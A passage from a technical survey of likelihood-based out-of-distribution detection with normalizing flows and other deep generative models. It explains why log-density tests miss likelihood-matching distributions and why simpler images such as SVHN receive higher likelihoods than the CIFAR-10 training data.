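For the bell curve, A can contain the negative point of each pair, so that a = 1/2. With λ = 1/2, C is 3/4, and the share of negative samples falls from one half to one third. As λ approaches zero, Q approaches the distribution of |X|. Because λ stays above zero in the proof, Q can produce every input that P can, so even perfect knowledge of the support of P would not reveal that samples came from Q.

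The argument doesn't require φ to come from the true density. It could be the log-density of a badly fitted Glow or the distance to the nearest training example. But the proposition only gives a Q that defeats a particular statistic, and that Q need not defeat another. A test based only on the sign of x detects |X| but not N(0, 0.1²), whose samples are positive half the time, just like those of P. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each statistic gains power against some out-distributions by losing power against others, so ranking detectors means little without specifying which out-distributions matter. They compare this to judging two multivariate distributions by a single marginal, which can match even when everything else differs.

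### How to construct a match

In a discrete example from Zhang and colleagues, P gives the same probability to c different elements. Q can then move their combined probability onto any subset of them without changing the distribution of log p. A fair die is an extreme case because all six faces have log-probability −log 6, so a loaded die that always shows a three is likelihood-matching.

Let P be the distribution of 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The probability of a sequence under P depends only on how many heads it contains, so the roughly 2.4 × 10²³ sequences with exactly 75 heads are all equally likely. Let Q draw a sequence from P and then sort it so that all the heads come first. Sorting doesn't change the number of heads, so the log-probability stays the same. A person would find a run of about 75 heads followed only by tails very suspicious, but a test on the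 log-probability flags sequences from Q no more often than sequences from P.

Symmetry can also produce a distribution Q that the log-density cannot tell apart from P. If P contains every photograph and its mirror image equally often, then flipping every right-facing car to face left gives a Q whose images have the same distribution of log-densities under P as P's own. One can also build a close match from a large pool of foreign images by replacing each image drawn from P with a foreign one of nearly the same log-density. This works whenever the pool covers the range of log-densities that P produces, whatever the foreign images look like.

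Zhang and colleagues illustrate the continuous case in the plane. P is a normal distribution with two independent coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If r is a point's distance from the origin, then

$$\log p(x)=-\log(2\pi)-\tfrac12 r^2 ,$$

and the level sets are circles. They define two out-distributions:

- Q draws a point from P and flips the sign of x₂ if the point is in the top-left or bottom-right quadrant. Every sample ends up in the top-right or bottom-left quadrant.
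- R draws a point from P and moves it to (z, z), where z² = r²/2. Every sample ends up on the diagonal, at its original distance from the origin.

Under P, r² exceeds c with probability e^(−c/2), so a false positive rate of 5% puts the cut-off at r² = 5.99, a log-density of −4.83. Q and R have the same distribution of r as P, so the test flags 5% of each distribution. On a scatter plot, though, P is a round cloud, Q fills two opposite quadrants and R lies on a straight line.

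The best test against Q has an AUC of 0.75, for the same reason as with |X|. Against R it has an AUC of 1, because P puts zero probability on the diagonal, and one sample is enough to decide. This perfect score might look like a trick that depends on an infinitely thin line. But suppose Q keeps only a fraction f of every level set, measured by P's own probability, and spreads the mass of the level set over that part in proportion to p. An in-distribution input falls outside the part that Q keeps with probability 1 − f, and otherwise there is a tie. The best AUC is therefore

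$$(1-f)+\tfrac12 f = 1-\tfrac12 f .$$

For the two quadrants, f is 1/2. For a one-degree arc of each circle, f is 1/360 and the best AUC is 0.999. The AUC of the log-density is 0.5 in every case.

### How much information goes missing?

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how strongly a typical sample from Q counts as evidence against P. The chain rule divides it between the statistic and everything else. Let t = log p(x). Because x determines t, the likelihood ratio factorizes:

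$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\frac{q(t)}{p(t)}\cdot\frac{q(x\mid t)}{p(x\mid t)} .$$

Taking logarithms and averaging over samples from Q gives

$$KL(Q\,\|\,P)=\underbrace{KL(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)}_{\text{visible}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\big[KL(Q(\cdot\mid t)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid t))\big]}_{\text{hidden}} .$$

The divergence between the in- and out-distributions has a visible part, which is the divergence between their distributions of log-density values, and a hidden part, which is the average divergence within level sets. A test on log p can use only the visible part, which is zero for a likelihood-matching out-distribution. The table gives both parts in bits for the examples so far.

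| In-distribution P | Out-distribution Q | Total | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | N(0, 0.1²) | 2.61 | 2.61 | 0 |
| N(0, 1) | N(4, 1) | 11.54 | 10.54 | 1.00 |
| N(0, 1) | absolute value of X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Normal in the plane | two quadrants | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Normal in the plane | one-degree arc | 8.49 | 0 | 8.49 |
| 100 biased coin flips | sorted flips | about 77 | 0 | about 77 |

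The log-density retains everything that distinguishes N(0, 0.1²) from P. The threshold test fails there only because it flags the wrong end of the log-density's range. With N(4, 1), the log-density discards one bit, the sign. The sign is almost always positive under Q, so losing it lowers the threshold test's AUC only slightly, from the best possible 0.998 to 0.995. With the sorted coin flips, the log-density discards all 77 bits.

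The hidden part is zero whenever q is constant along each level set of p. P and Q then spread their mass within each level set in the same way, so log p contains all the evidence for telling them apart. A uniform Q satisfies this condition, and Järve and colleagues showed that the threshold test is optimal in that case. There is no particular reason to expect the distribution of photographs of a different subject to satisfy it.

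A match need not be exact to do damage. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the power of any test on log p exceeds its false positive rate by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,KL(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)} ,$$

with the divergence measured in natural units (one bit is about 0.69 of them). If the visible part is 0.02, a test that flags 5% of in-distribution inputs can flag at most 15% of the OOD inputs, however large the hidden part is.

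### From the plane to images

The construction of R also works for a normalizing flow, whose noise vector z has the same dimension as the image x. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that a smooth invertible map leaves the KL divergence between two distributions unchanged. Mapping x to z therefore loses no information about how the distributions differ, and the loss occurs when the log-density reduces z and the volume term to one number.

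Some flows have a volume term that is the same for every input, such as the special version of Glow that Nalisnick's group trained in 2018. The log-density of such a flow is a constant minus |z|²/2, where |z| is the length of z, so each level set consists of the images decoded from a sphere. We can construct R by drawing z from the noise distribution, replacing it with |z|u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1, and decoding the result. Since |z|u has the same length as z, it decodes to an image with the same log-density.

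For 3,072 independent standard normal coordinates, |z| is nearly always close to √3072, about 55.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The vectors |z|u therefore have almost the same length, and they all point the same way. Unless the decoder is extremely sensitive to small changes in z, they decode to nearly the same picture. A detector with a false positive rate of 5% would accept 95% of these near-copies.

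Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) make a similar point with five coordinates in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*. A test on the length of z accepts the vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) because its length is typical, although all of that length comes from one coordinate. This example is fairly mild, since a standard normal coordinate is at least that far from zero about 2.5% of the time. In 3,072 dimensions, the corresponding vector has a coordinate 55 standard deviations from zero, and the probability of a coordinate at least that far out is around 10⁻⁶⁶⁹. The vector's density still equals that of every other vector of the same length. It is suspicious because it belongs to a class we can describe in advance, vectors with nearly all their length in one coordinate, which P almost never produces and some Q might.

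The direction u can also come from a foreign image. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried something close to this with an ordinary Glow that has 768 noise coordinates, trained on the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST. They encoded foreign images, rescaled each z to length √768, the typical length for the training data, and decoded it. The results still resembled the original foreign images, so what made those images foreign was evidently mostly in the direction of z. The rescaling matched the noise term but not necessarily the whole log-density, because the volume term in an ordinary Glow varies from image to image.

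Their other manipulation works on the whole log-density and requires no access to the model's parameters. They changed the contrast of the foreign images until the two histograms of log-density roughly coincided. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, doubling the contrast of the SVHN house numbers achieved this. They then compared two tests on batches of images. One measures how far the batch's average log-density is from the training average. The other, their own, cuts each full noise vector into shorter pieces, computes the mean and covariance of the pieces, and measures how far these are from those of standard normal noise. The table gives AUCs for batches of 5 and 10 images.

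| Trained on | Foreign images (contrast factor) | Log-density, 5 / 10 | Noise vectors, 5 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CelebA (0.08) | 0.507 / 0.552 | 0.997 / 1.000 |
| SVHN | ImageNet (0.07) | 0.484 / 0.425 | 0.978 / 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (2.0) | 0.335 / 0.272 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (0.3) | 0.284 / 0.235 | 0.843 / 0.945 |

Only the first row and perhaps the second come close to a true match. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the foreign batches lie closer to the training average than held-out batches from the training collection do, so the log-densities still differ and carry some information. In all four rows, though, the noise vectors contain much information that the average log-density lacks. A face at 8% of its normal contrast is almost a grey rectangle, and few people would deploy a detector against such pictures. House numbers with doubled contrast are a more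 realistic input.

### Distance from the average

The inverted results on images suggest flagging unusually high log-densities as well as unusually low ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed such a test. For a single input, its statistic is |log p(x) − m|, where m is the average log-density of the training data. The test can catch samples from N(0, 0.1²) at some thresholds, because their log-densities cluster near the maximum.

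The distance of log p from its average cannot detect an out-distribution that matches the likelihoods of P, because it is a function of log p. If log p has the same distribution under P and Q, so does anything computed from it. In the plane, the average of log p is −log(2π) − 1, and the distance from it is |r²/2 − 1|. At a false positive rate of 5%, the cut-off for this distance is 2.00. Points near the origin are at most 1 away from the average, so the test flags exactly the points with r² above 5.99. The original test flags the same points, which make up 5% of samples from each of P, Q and R.

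Zhang and colleagues claim more broadly that the distance test is no better than chance whenever a test on the log-probability is no better than chance. This is true if "no better than chance" means that log p has the same distribution under P and Q, but an AUC of 0.5 does not guarantee that. For example, suppose log p is normally distributed with the same mean under P and Q, but its standard deviation is three times as large under Q. Thresholding log p then gives an AUC of 0.5, while thresholding its distance from the mean gives 0.80. So when a published table reports an AUC near 0.5, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, one needs to see the histograms of log p before concluding that every test on it will fail.

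### Larger batches

A larger batch of inputs does not help a detector that uses only log-densities tell P from a likelihood-matching Q, although more data usually makes up for a weak test. Suppose the detector receives M inputs from one source and stores the log-density of each. These are M independent numbers, and each has the same distribution under Q as under P, so the whole list does too. Its mean, variance, histogram and any other summary are therefore useless for every M. In terms of the chain rule, the divergence of a batch is M times the divergence of one input, and its visible part remains zero because the visible part for each input is zero.

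Log p discards the sign of each sample, but a detector that also stores the sign can accumulate evidence across samples. Five samples from Q, the distribution of |X|, are always all positive, while five samples from N(0,1) are all positive with probability 1/32, or 3.1%. Flagging all-positive batches of five therefore catches every batch from Q with a false positive rate of 3.1%. At the same false positive rate, a test that uses only the five log-densities catches 3.1% of the batches from Q.

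The 2019 typicality test was designed for batches. It flags a batch when

$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(-\log p(x_i)\big)-\hat H\right|$$

is too large, where Ĥ is the average negative log-density of the training images. To set the threshold, Nalisnick and colleagues drew 50 batches with replacement from held-out images and took the 99th percentile of the statistic. They argue that a large enough batch will expose any Q unless Q's typical set lies inside that of the model. A likelihood-matching Q is just such an exception, because its batches have the same average log-density as batches from P. In fact the test is easier to defeat than that, since it uses only the average. Any Q with the right average log-density escapes it in large batches, even if the histogram has a different shape.

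In one experiment, they trained a PixelCNN on FashionMNIST and tested it on NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces, and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The histograms of log-density for FashionMNIST and NotMNIST overlapped almost perfectly. The table gives the share of batches that each of four tests flagged. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares whole histograms of log-densities. Maximum mean discrepancy and the kernelized Stein discrepancy use the gradient of the log-density with respect to the pixels, which has one component per pixel.

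| Test | NotMNIST, M = 2 | NotMNIST, M = 10 | NotMNIST, M = 25 | MNIST, M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 36% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| Kernelized Stein discrepancy | 8% | 61% | 99% | 70% |

The typicality test flagged 3% to 5% of FashionMNIST batches, and it flagged batches of letters slightly less often than that, even though FashionMNIST was the data it should have accepted. Increasing the batch size from two images to 25 did not help. The tests that used gradients detected the letters easily with 25 images, but did clearly worse than the log-density on the digits. This is the trade-off that Zhang and colleagues describe, though their proposition shows only that each statistic misses some distributions, which may not include any of interest.

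Whether two collections of images match in log-density also depends on the model. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the typicality test flagged 8% of NotMNIST batches of size 2, 69% at size 10 and all at size 25. With a variational autoencoder, it flagged 99% even at size 2. Each model has its own level sets, and the NotMNIST letters happened to spread over the PixelCNN's in nearly the same way as the FashionMNIST clothing.

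Nalisnick and colleagues found another near-match with a Glow trained on CelebA faces. The log-densities of faces, CIFAR-10 images and CIFAR-100 images all peaked at nearly the same value. The CIFAR images were even closer to the training average than held-out faces were, so no threshold on distance from that average could have rejected them and kept the faces. Nalisnick and colleagues call this overlap a "fundamental limitation" of the likelihood distributions that deep generative models produce. This example is weaker evidence than the letters, because other flows separate faces from CIFAR images reasonably well, with AUCs of 0.748 and 0.921 in later experiments by Kim's and Kamkari's groups. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also had trouble getting Glow to give training and held-out faces the same distribution of log-densities, and they warn that comparisons on CelebA may therefore be unfair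 to the typicality test.

The results for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 are harder to interpret. With 150 images per batch, the typicality test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, which suggests that the two log-density distributions nearly match and that much of the difference between the datasets is hidden from the log-density. However, the test on full noise vectors reached an AUC of only about 0.7 on this pair, even with batches of 200. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to their Glow model, which failed to generate meaningful CIFAR-10 images. They may be right, but the result also shows that evidence can be present in the noise vectors in principle and still be difficult to extract. The chain rule measures the evidence available to a test built with full knowledge of P and Q, and a detector built without access to Q may recover much less of it.

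Newer methods try to use more of the available information. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that the well-known fixes still rely on one or a few numbers computed from the likelihood. Its own method, which works on batches, records the response at every node of a probabilistic circuit, a model that combines simple distributions through sums and products. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) tests whether the whole noise vector fits the distribution it should have.

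### Where the result stops

Proposition 1 requires some level sets on which x can vary. The exponential distribution, with density p(x) = e^(−x) for x ≥ 0, has none. Its log-density is log p(x) = −x, so every level set is a single point and the log-density determines the input. Any out-distribution Q therefore has a different distribution of log p from P.

The threshold test can still fail. At a false positive rate of 5%, it flags every x above 3.00. If Q is uniform between 0 and 0.1, the test flags nothing, and its AUC is 0.048. The best test against this Q has an AUC of 0.95 and can also use log p alone, because log p retains all the information in x. The threshold test fails here because it flags the wrong values. More generally, any fixed rule for flagging inputs will miss a Q that puts all its mass on inputs the rule accepts.

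Level sets can be single points in one dimension, but in two or more dimensions the level sets of a smooth density are ordinarily curves or surfaces, along which Q can move mass. There are only finitely many digital images, so a model could in principle give each one a different probability, and every level set would then contain a single image. But a computer that stores the log-probability as a 32-bit number has at most about 4.3 billion values available, and there are 2^24576 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Enormous numbers of images must therefore share the same stored value. The proposition applies to these stored values, which are what the detector uses, as long as P can produce more than one of the images that share a value.

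A more serious restriction is that exact matches under the true density can occur only inside the support of P. If P can never produce the inputs that come from Q, its true density is zero at those inputs, so their log-densities cannot match those of in-distribution inputs. Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable, though untestable, to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from a distribution of animals and vehicles. On that assumption, high-contrast house numbers can match CIFAR-10 images in log-density only under a fitted model, which gives positive density to images that the true distribution excludes. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the failures on images to estimation error.

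The proposition also cannot explain the best-known result in the field, that flows trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to the animals and vehicles they were trained on. Hidden information can explain why a detector is reduced to guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, when the log-densities of two datasets have the same distribution. But these flows reach only 0.06 or 0.07 against unmodified SVHN images. The log-densities of the two datasets are very different, so the visible part of the divergence is large.

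## Why do simpler images get higher likelihoods than the training data?

Images of house numbers look simpler than the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 because they have large areas of one colour, mild contrast and little fine detail. Researchers have measured simplicity by the variance of the pixels, by entropy, by how easily a network can predict one pixel from others, and by the number of independent directions in which the images vary. Each measure is tied to a different explanation of why simpler images get higher likelihoods, but the explanations largely describe the same property, as an example with two pixels shows.

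Let P be a normal distribution over pairs of neighbouring pixels, where each pixel has mean 0 and variance 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.9. Let Q be the same but with a correlation of 0.99, so neighbours in Q are more alike. A model that has learned P perfectly gives samples from Q a log-density 0.62 bits higher, on average, than it gives samples from P. For an image made of 100 independent pairs, the threshold test would have an AUC below 0.001.

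### Smaller variance

Nalisnick and colleagues looked for a formula that would predict which of two collections scores higher. They approximated the log-density near a point x₀ by a quadratic:

$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^{\top}(x-x_0) + \tfrac12 (x-x_0)^{\top} C\,(x-x_0),$$

where g is the gradient of the log-density at x₀ and C is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply it curves. Now average this over Q and subtract the average over P. The constant cancels. If both distributions have their mean at x₀, the gradient term vanishes too, and what remains is

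$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(C\,(\Sigma_Q-\Sigma_P)\big),$$

where Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Near a peak the log-density curves downwards, so C is negative and the distribution with the smaller spread scores higher. For the bell curves N(0,1) and N(0, 0.1²), C is −1 and the formula gives ½ × 0.99, or about 0.50. That is exactly the gap between the average log-densities of −0.92 and −1.42, because the log-density of a normal distribution really is quadratic.

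C is hard to compute for an ordinary Glow, so Nalisnick and colleagues worked with their constant-volume version, whose layers may shift pixel values but not rescale them. The only other operation that changes volume mixes the three colour channels, and it does so by the same factor for every image. With some simplification, C then reduces to one negative number per channel. They inserted the measured variances, summed over all 1,024 pixel positions with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

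| Colour channel | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.9 | 49.6 | 12.3 |
| Second | 59.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |
| Third | 68.1 | 53.6 | 14.5 |

The predicted advantage of the house numbers is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right) \ge 0,$$

where σ² is the variance of the flow's noise and the α's depend on the network's weights. Squares cannot be negative, so SVHN comes out ahead for any weights. This would explain why neither early stopping nor averaging five models helped. It also explains why the inversion runs in only one direction, since a model of this type trained on SVHN would favour SVHN as well. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

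If this explanation is right, shrinking the variance by moving every pixel value towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood, and it did for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Of the datasets compared, ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest, and the model trained on ImageNet gives SVHN much higher likelihoods than ImageNet and the two CIFAR datasets modestly higher ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues later found that doubling the contrast of SVHN images brought their log-densities roughly into line with CIFAR-10's, which also fits this explanation.

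The formula is still rough, as Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge. The mean images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ by up to 38 brightness levels out of 256 at some positions, which is not negligible given a typical pixel standard deviation of about 60 levels. The final expression also applies only to the constant-volume model and ignores correlations between pixels. In the two-pixel example, each pixel has variance 1 under both P and Q, so a formula that uses only the variance of each pixel would predict no difference. The full quadratic formula includes the covariance and gives the correct difference of 0.62 bits, which shows that smoothness can raise the likelihood without any change in contrast.

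### Lower entropy

Entropy takes both contrast and correlation into account. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the inversion with a more general form of the identity that Kim, Phee and Yoon later applied to tables. It also covers an imperfect model, with density p_θ. Adding and subtracting log q inside the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta(x)] = \mathbb{E}_Q[\log q(x)] - \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right] = -H(Q) - KL(Q\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

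The same identity holds with P in place of Q. Foreign inputs therefore score higher on average exactly when

$$H(P)-H(Q) \;>\; KL(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-KL(P\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

The last term measures how badly the model fits its training distribution. For a perfect model it is zero, which recovers the earlier condition that the entropy gap must exceed the divergence. In the two-pixel example, the entropy of Q is lower by 1.63 bits and the divergence is 1.01 bits, which leaves the 0.62 bits.

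Samples from a lower-entropy distribution Q score higher on average under P than P's own samples only if Q's divergence from P is smaller than the entropy difference. The narrow bell curve Q = N(0, 0.1²) has 3.32 bits less entropy than P = N(0,1) and diverges from it by only 2.61 bits, so its samples score higher. Moving Q's centre to 4 leaves its entropy unchanged but raises the divergence to about 14 bits, so its samples score far lower than P's. With these widths, Q's samples score higher only when its centre is within about one unit of P's.

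A higher average doesn't guarantee a low AUC, because a few extreme values could produce it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem close this gap with Chebyshev's inequality. Let μ be the average amount by which the log-density of a random foreign input exceeds that of a random in-distribution input, and let s² be the variance of that difference. If μ is positive, then

$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{s^2}{\mu^2}.$$

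For 100 independent pixel pairs this bound is 0.085, which is loose but already describes a detector that is nearly always wrong.

The identity holds whenever these quantities are finite, so no experiment could refute it, but experiments could establish whether CIFAR-10 really has so much more entropy than SVHN. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure this, since entropy is very hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, and relied on the observation that CIFAR-10 looks far more complex. Published likelihoods provide only upper bounds, because the divergence is never negative and a model's average score on a dataset is therefore at least the dataset's entropy. Glow scores 2.057 bits per dimension when trained and tested on SVHN, so SVHN's entropy is at most that. The score of 3.464 for CIFAR-10 does not show that its entropy is higher, since some unknown part of the score may come from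 poor fit.

### What happens when the entropy goes up?

If low entropy causes the inversion, raising the entropy of the out-of-distribution images should remove it. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested this by adding Gaussian noise to images of house numbers but not to the in-distribution images. With Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, the AUC rose steadily with the amount of noise. It approached 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01, or between two and three brightness levels out of 256.

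They also derived a lower bound on the gap between the two average log-densities. The entropy power inequality, a standard result, limits from below how much entropy independent noise adds. If the noisy house numbers have distribution Q′, the noise has standard deviation σ and there are d dimensions, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\log p_\theta] \;\ge\; \frac d2\log\!\left(e^{2H(Q)/d}+2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right)-H(P)-KL(P\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

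The last two terms together are the model's average score on data like its training data, which was 3.464 bits per dimension for the 2018 Glow. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0104 alone has that much entropy. Any image with at least that much noise added must therefore score worse on average than CIFAR-10 images do, whatever the image shows and whatever density the model has learned. Kim and Yoon observed the crossing at almost exactly this noise level, assuming that their Glow fits CIFAR-10 about as well as the earlier one.

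The experiment is also evidence against the simplest version of the variance explanation. Pixels in the house-number images have a variance of around 0.05, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds only 0.0001, or 0.2%. The AUC still rises from near 0 to near 1, because the noise makes neighbouring pixels differ in ways that the model cannot predict. However, enough noise would lower the likelihood of any photograph, so this result does not show that the original house numbers get high likelihoods because of their low entropy.

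A working detector cannot add noise only to the foreign images, because its task is to identify them. Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), instead estimates how foreign each image is, using a separate image network pretrained on ImageNet. It finds the highest cosine similarity, λ, between the network's features for the test image and those for the training images. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the test image and uses the flow's log-density of the noisy image as the score. Kim and Yoon tested SPEM on ten pairs with ResFlow, a flow built from residual networks. The table shows the five pairs that they regard as known failures of the likelihood test. In the noise-only column, the flow receives noise of the chosen strength without the image. In the last column, λ itself is the score, and no flow is used.

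| Trained on | Foreign images | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

Nearly all of the very large improvement over the plain likelihood seems to come from the similarity score. Discarding the image improves the results slightly, and discarding the flow as well improves them slightly more. Kim and Yoon do not claim to beat the similarity score, and they take the noise-only result as a sign that entropy affects the likelihood more than content does. A more modest reading is that the flow measures the strength of the noise, which the similarity score had already determined.

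They also tried to show that the flow contributes to detection. They replaced λ with random numbers whose distributions differed only slightly between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, so that λ alone gave an AUC of about 0.76. SPEM then reached AUCs of 0.78 to 0.82. However, all three tests used a flow trained on SVHN, for which the plain likelihood already gives an AUC above 0.99, so adding the noise made a nearly perfect detector much worse.

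Another experiment by Kim and Yoon suggests that entropy is only part of the explanation. They trained Glow on several datasets and used pure Gaussian noise of varying strength as the out-distribution. The model trained on SVHN began to detect the noise at a lower strength than the models trained on the two CIFAR datasets, as its lower entropy would suggest. The CelebA model behaved much more like the SVHN model, although they judge the entropy of CelebA to be comparable to that of CIFAR-10. They attribute the discrepancy to the divergence KL(Q‖P_θ), which their bounds do not control and which depends on what the network does with images it has never seen.

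### Pixels that are easy to predict

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined this directly by looking at what each layer of a flow computes. Glow and RealNVP consist mainly of coupling layers. A coupling layer divides its input into a part a that it keeps and a part b that it changes. A neural network reads a and outputs a shift t and a scale s, and the layer replaces b with

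$$b' = (b+t(a))\cdot e^{s(a)} .$$

The layer adds the sum of the values of s to the volume term of the log-density. A large s therefore raises the likelihood directly, but it also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, and large values lower the noise term. The net effect is a higher likelihood only if −t predicts b accurately.

The trade-off is easy to calculate for one pixel if no later layer changes it. Let v be the average squared error of the prediction. Apart from a constant, the pixel contributes on average

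$$s-\tfrac12\,v\,e^{2s},$$

which is largest when s = −½ log v. The contribution is then −½ log v, up to a constant, so halving the typical error adds one bit to the log-density. Training a flow by maximum likelihood rewards accurate prediction of some pixels from others, and nothing in this reward depends on what the picture shows.

In the two-pixel example, the best prediction of the second pixel under P is 0.9 times the first, with an average squared error of 0.19. The same rule has an error of only 0.028 on samples from Q. The smoother pairs are easier to predict even with a rule learned from rougher ones, and this smaller error accounts for the whole 0.62-bit advantage. A real network can gain more because s also depends on the surrounding pixels. Where those pixels all have the same colour, the network can predict that colour with a large s.

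This probably explains why the inversion came from the volume term in the ordinary Glow but persisted when Nalisnick and colleagues held that term constant. An ordinary Glow can raise s in a flat region, which increases the volume term. In the constant-volume Glow, the scale is fixed, so accurate predictions instead increase the noise term by leaving smaller remainders.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP on FashionMNIST clothing images and displayed its shifts and scales as images. RealNVP layers usually split the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each pixel to be predicted has known neighbours on all sides. The network predicted the missing pixels of MNIST digits well, although it had not been trained on digits. Its scales were largest in the black background and other patches of uniform colour. A RealNVP trained on ImageNet behaved the same way on celebrity faces as on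 its training images.

Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the checkerboard with a split into top and bottom halves, which leaves few neighbouring pixels to predict from. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected, but the second and third layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits. Since a network trained on clothing cannot infer one half of a digit from the other, they concluded that the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and that the second layer decodes it. They call this "coupling layer co-adaptation" and suspect that it also happens with the standard arrangement.

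The flow's noise vectors gave further evidence that it encodes appearance. When Kirichenko and colleagues arranged a vector's values in the shape of the image, the edges of the digit or house number were still recognisable. They also took a model trained on CelebA and drew new random values for the part of the noise vector that corresponds to the central 10 by 10 pixels. The decoded image had a face in the middle and was otherwise almost unchanged, even when the original was a house number.

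If local prediction causes the inversion, then making it harder should weaken the effect. They tried this in two ways:

- They changed which pixels each layer sees. With the split into halves, MNIST still scored higher than FashionMNIST on average, but by less. With a cyclic arrangement, in which each quarter of the image depends on the previous quarter and information needs several layers to return to where it started, FashionMNIST scored higher on average. For a model trained on CelebA, the faces came close to SVHN but remained slightly below it.
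- They forced the prediction network to pass its information through a narrow layer of 10, 50 or 100 numbers. The FashionMNIST model then gave the clothing the higher likelihood. The narrower the layer, the lower the digits scored, while the clothing's score stayed the same. On CelebA, with layers of 30 to 150 numbers, house numbers kept a small advantage.

These results are evidence that local prediction helps cause the higher likelihoods of simpler images. They also show that local prediction is hard to remove entirely from a model of colour photographs.

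Flows don't fail for lack of capacity. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to maximise the likelihood of one dataset and minimise that of another, and it separated the two completely. But this separation didn't generalise to other datasets. A flow trained to favour CIFAR-10 over CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and one trained to favour CIFAR-10 over SVHN gave CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

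Ordinary training does not require a flow to learn even one such distinction. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite training set, another density has exactly the same values on the training images and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of foreign images. The proof keeps the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training images that together hold at most half of the probability. It then moves all the remaining probability into even smaller balls around the foreign images. Both densities have the same training score, so which one a flow learns must depend on the network's design. The constructed density would fail immediately on held-out images, because it gives most of them a density of zero. A less drastic version would pass that test, since mixing 0.1% of some other distribution into a model lowers its average log-density on held-out images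 by at most 0.0014 bits per image, which is too little to notice.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained RealNVP on features from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. These features have 1,792 dimensions, over half as many as the raw images. The AUC rose from 0.063 to 0.9999 for CelebA against SVHN, but only from 0.060 to 0.733 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The improvement fits their explanation, but it could also come from what the classifier learned from over a million labelled photographs.

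Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with layers cover only flows built from coupling layers. Co-adaptation between those layers cannot explain why PixelCNN has the same problem, since it has none. The simpler mechanism may well apply to PixelCNN, because it predicts each pixel from earlier ones and a uniform patch is easy to predict in any order. In the published version of their paper, Kirichenko and colleagues write that flows often produce samples whose content resembles the training data, and that nobody has thoroughly studied how they do so if they mostly use local patterns. It therefore remains unclear why a CIFAR-10 model's samples do not look like house numbers.

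### High density in a thin region

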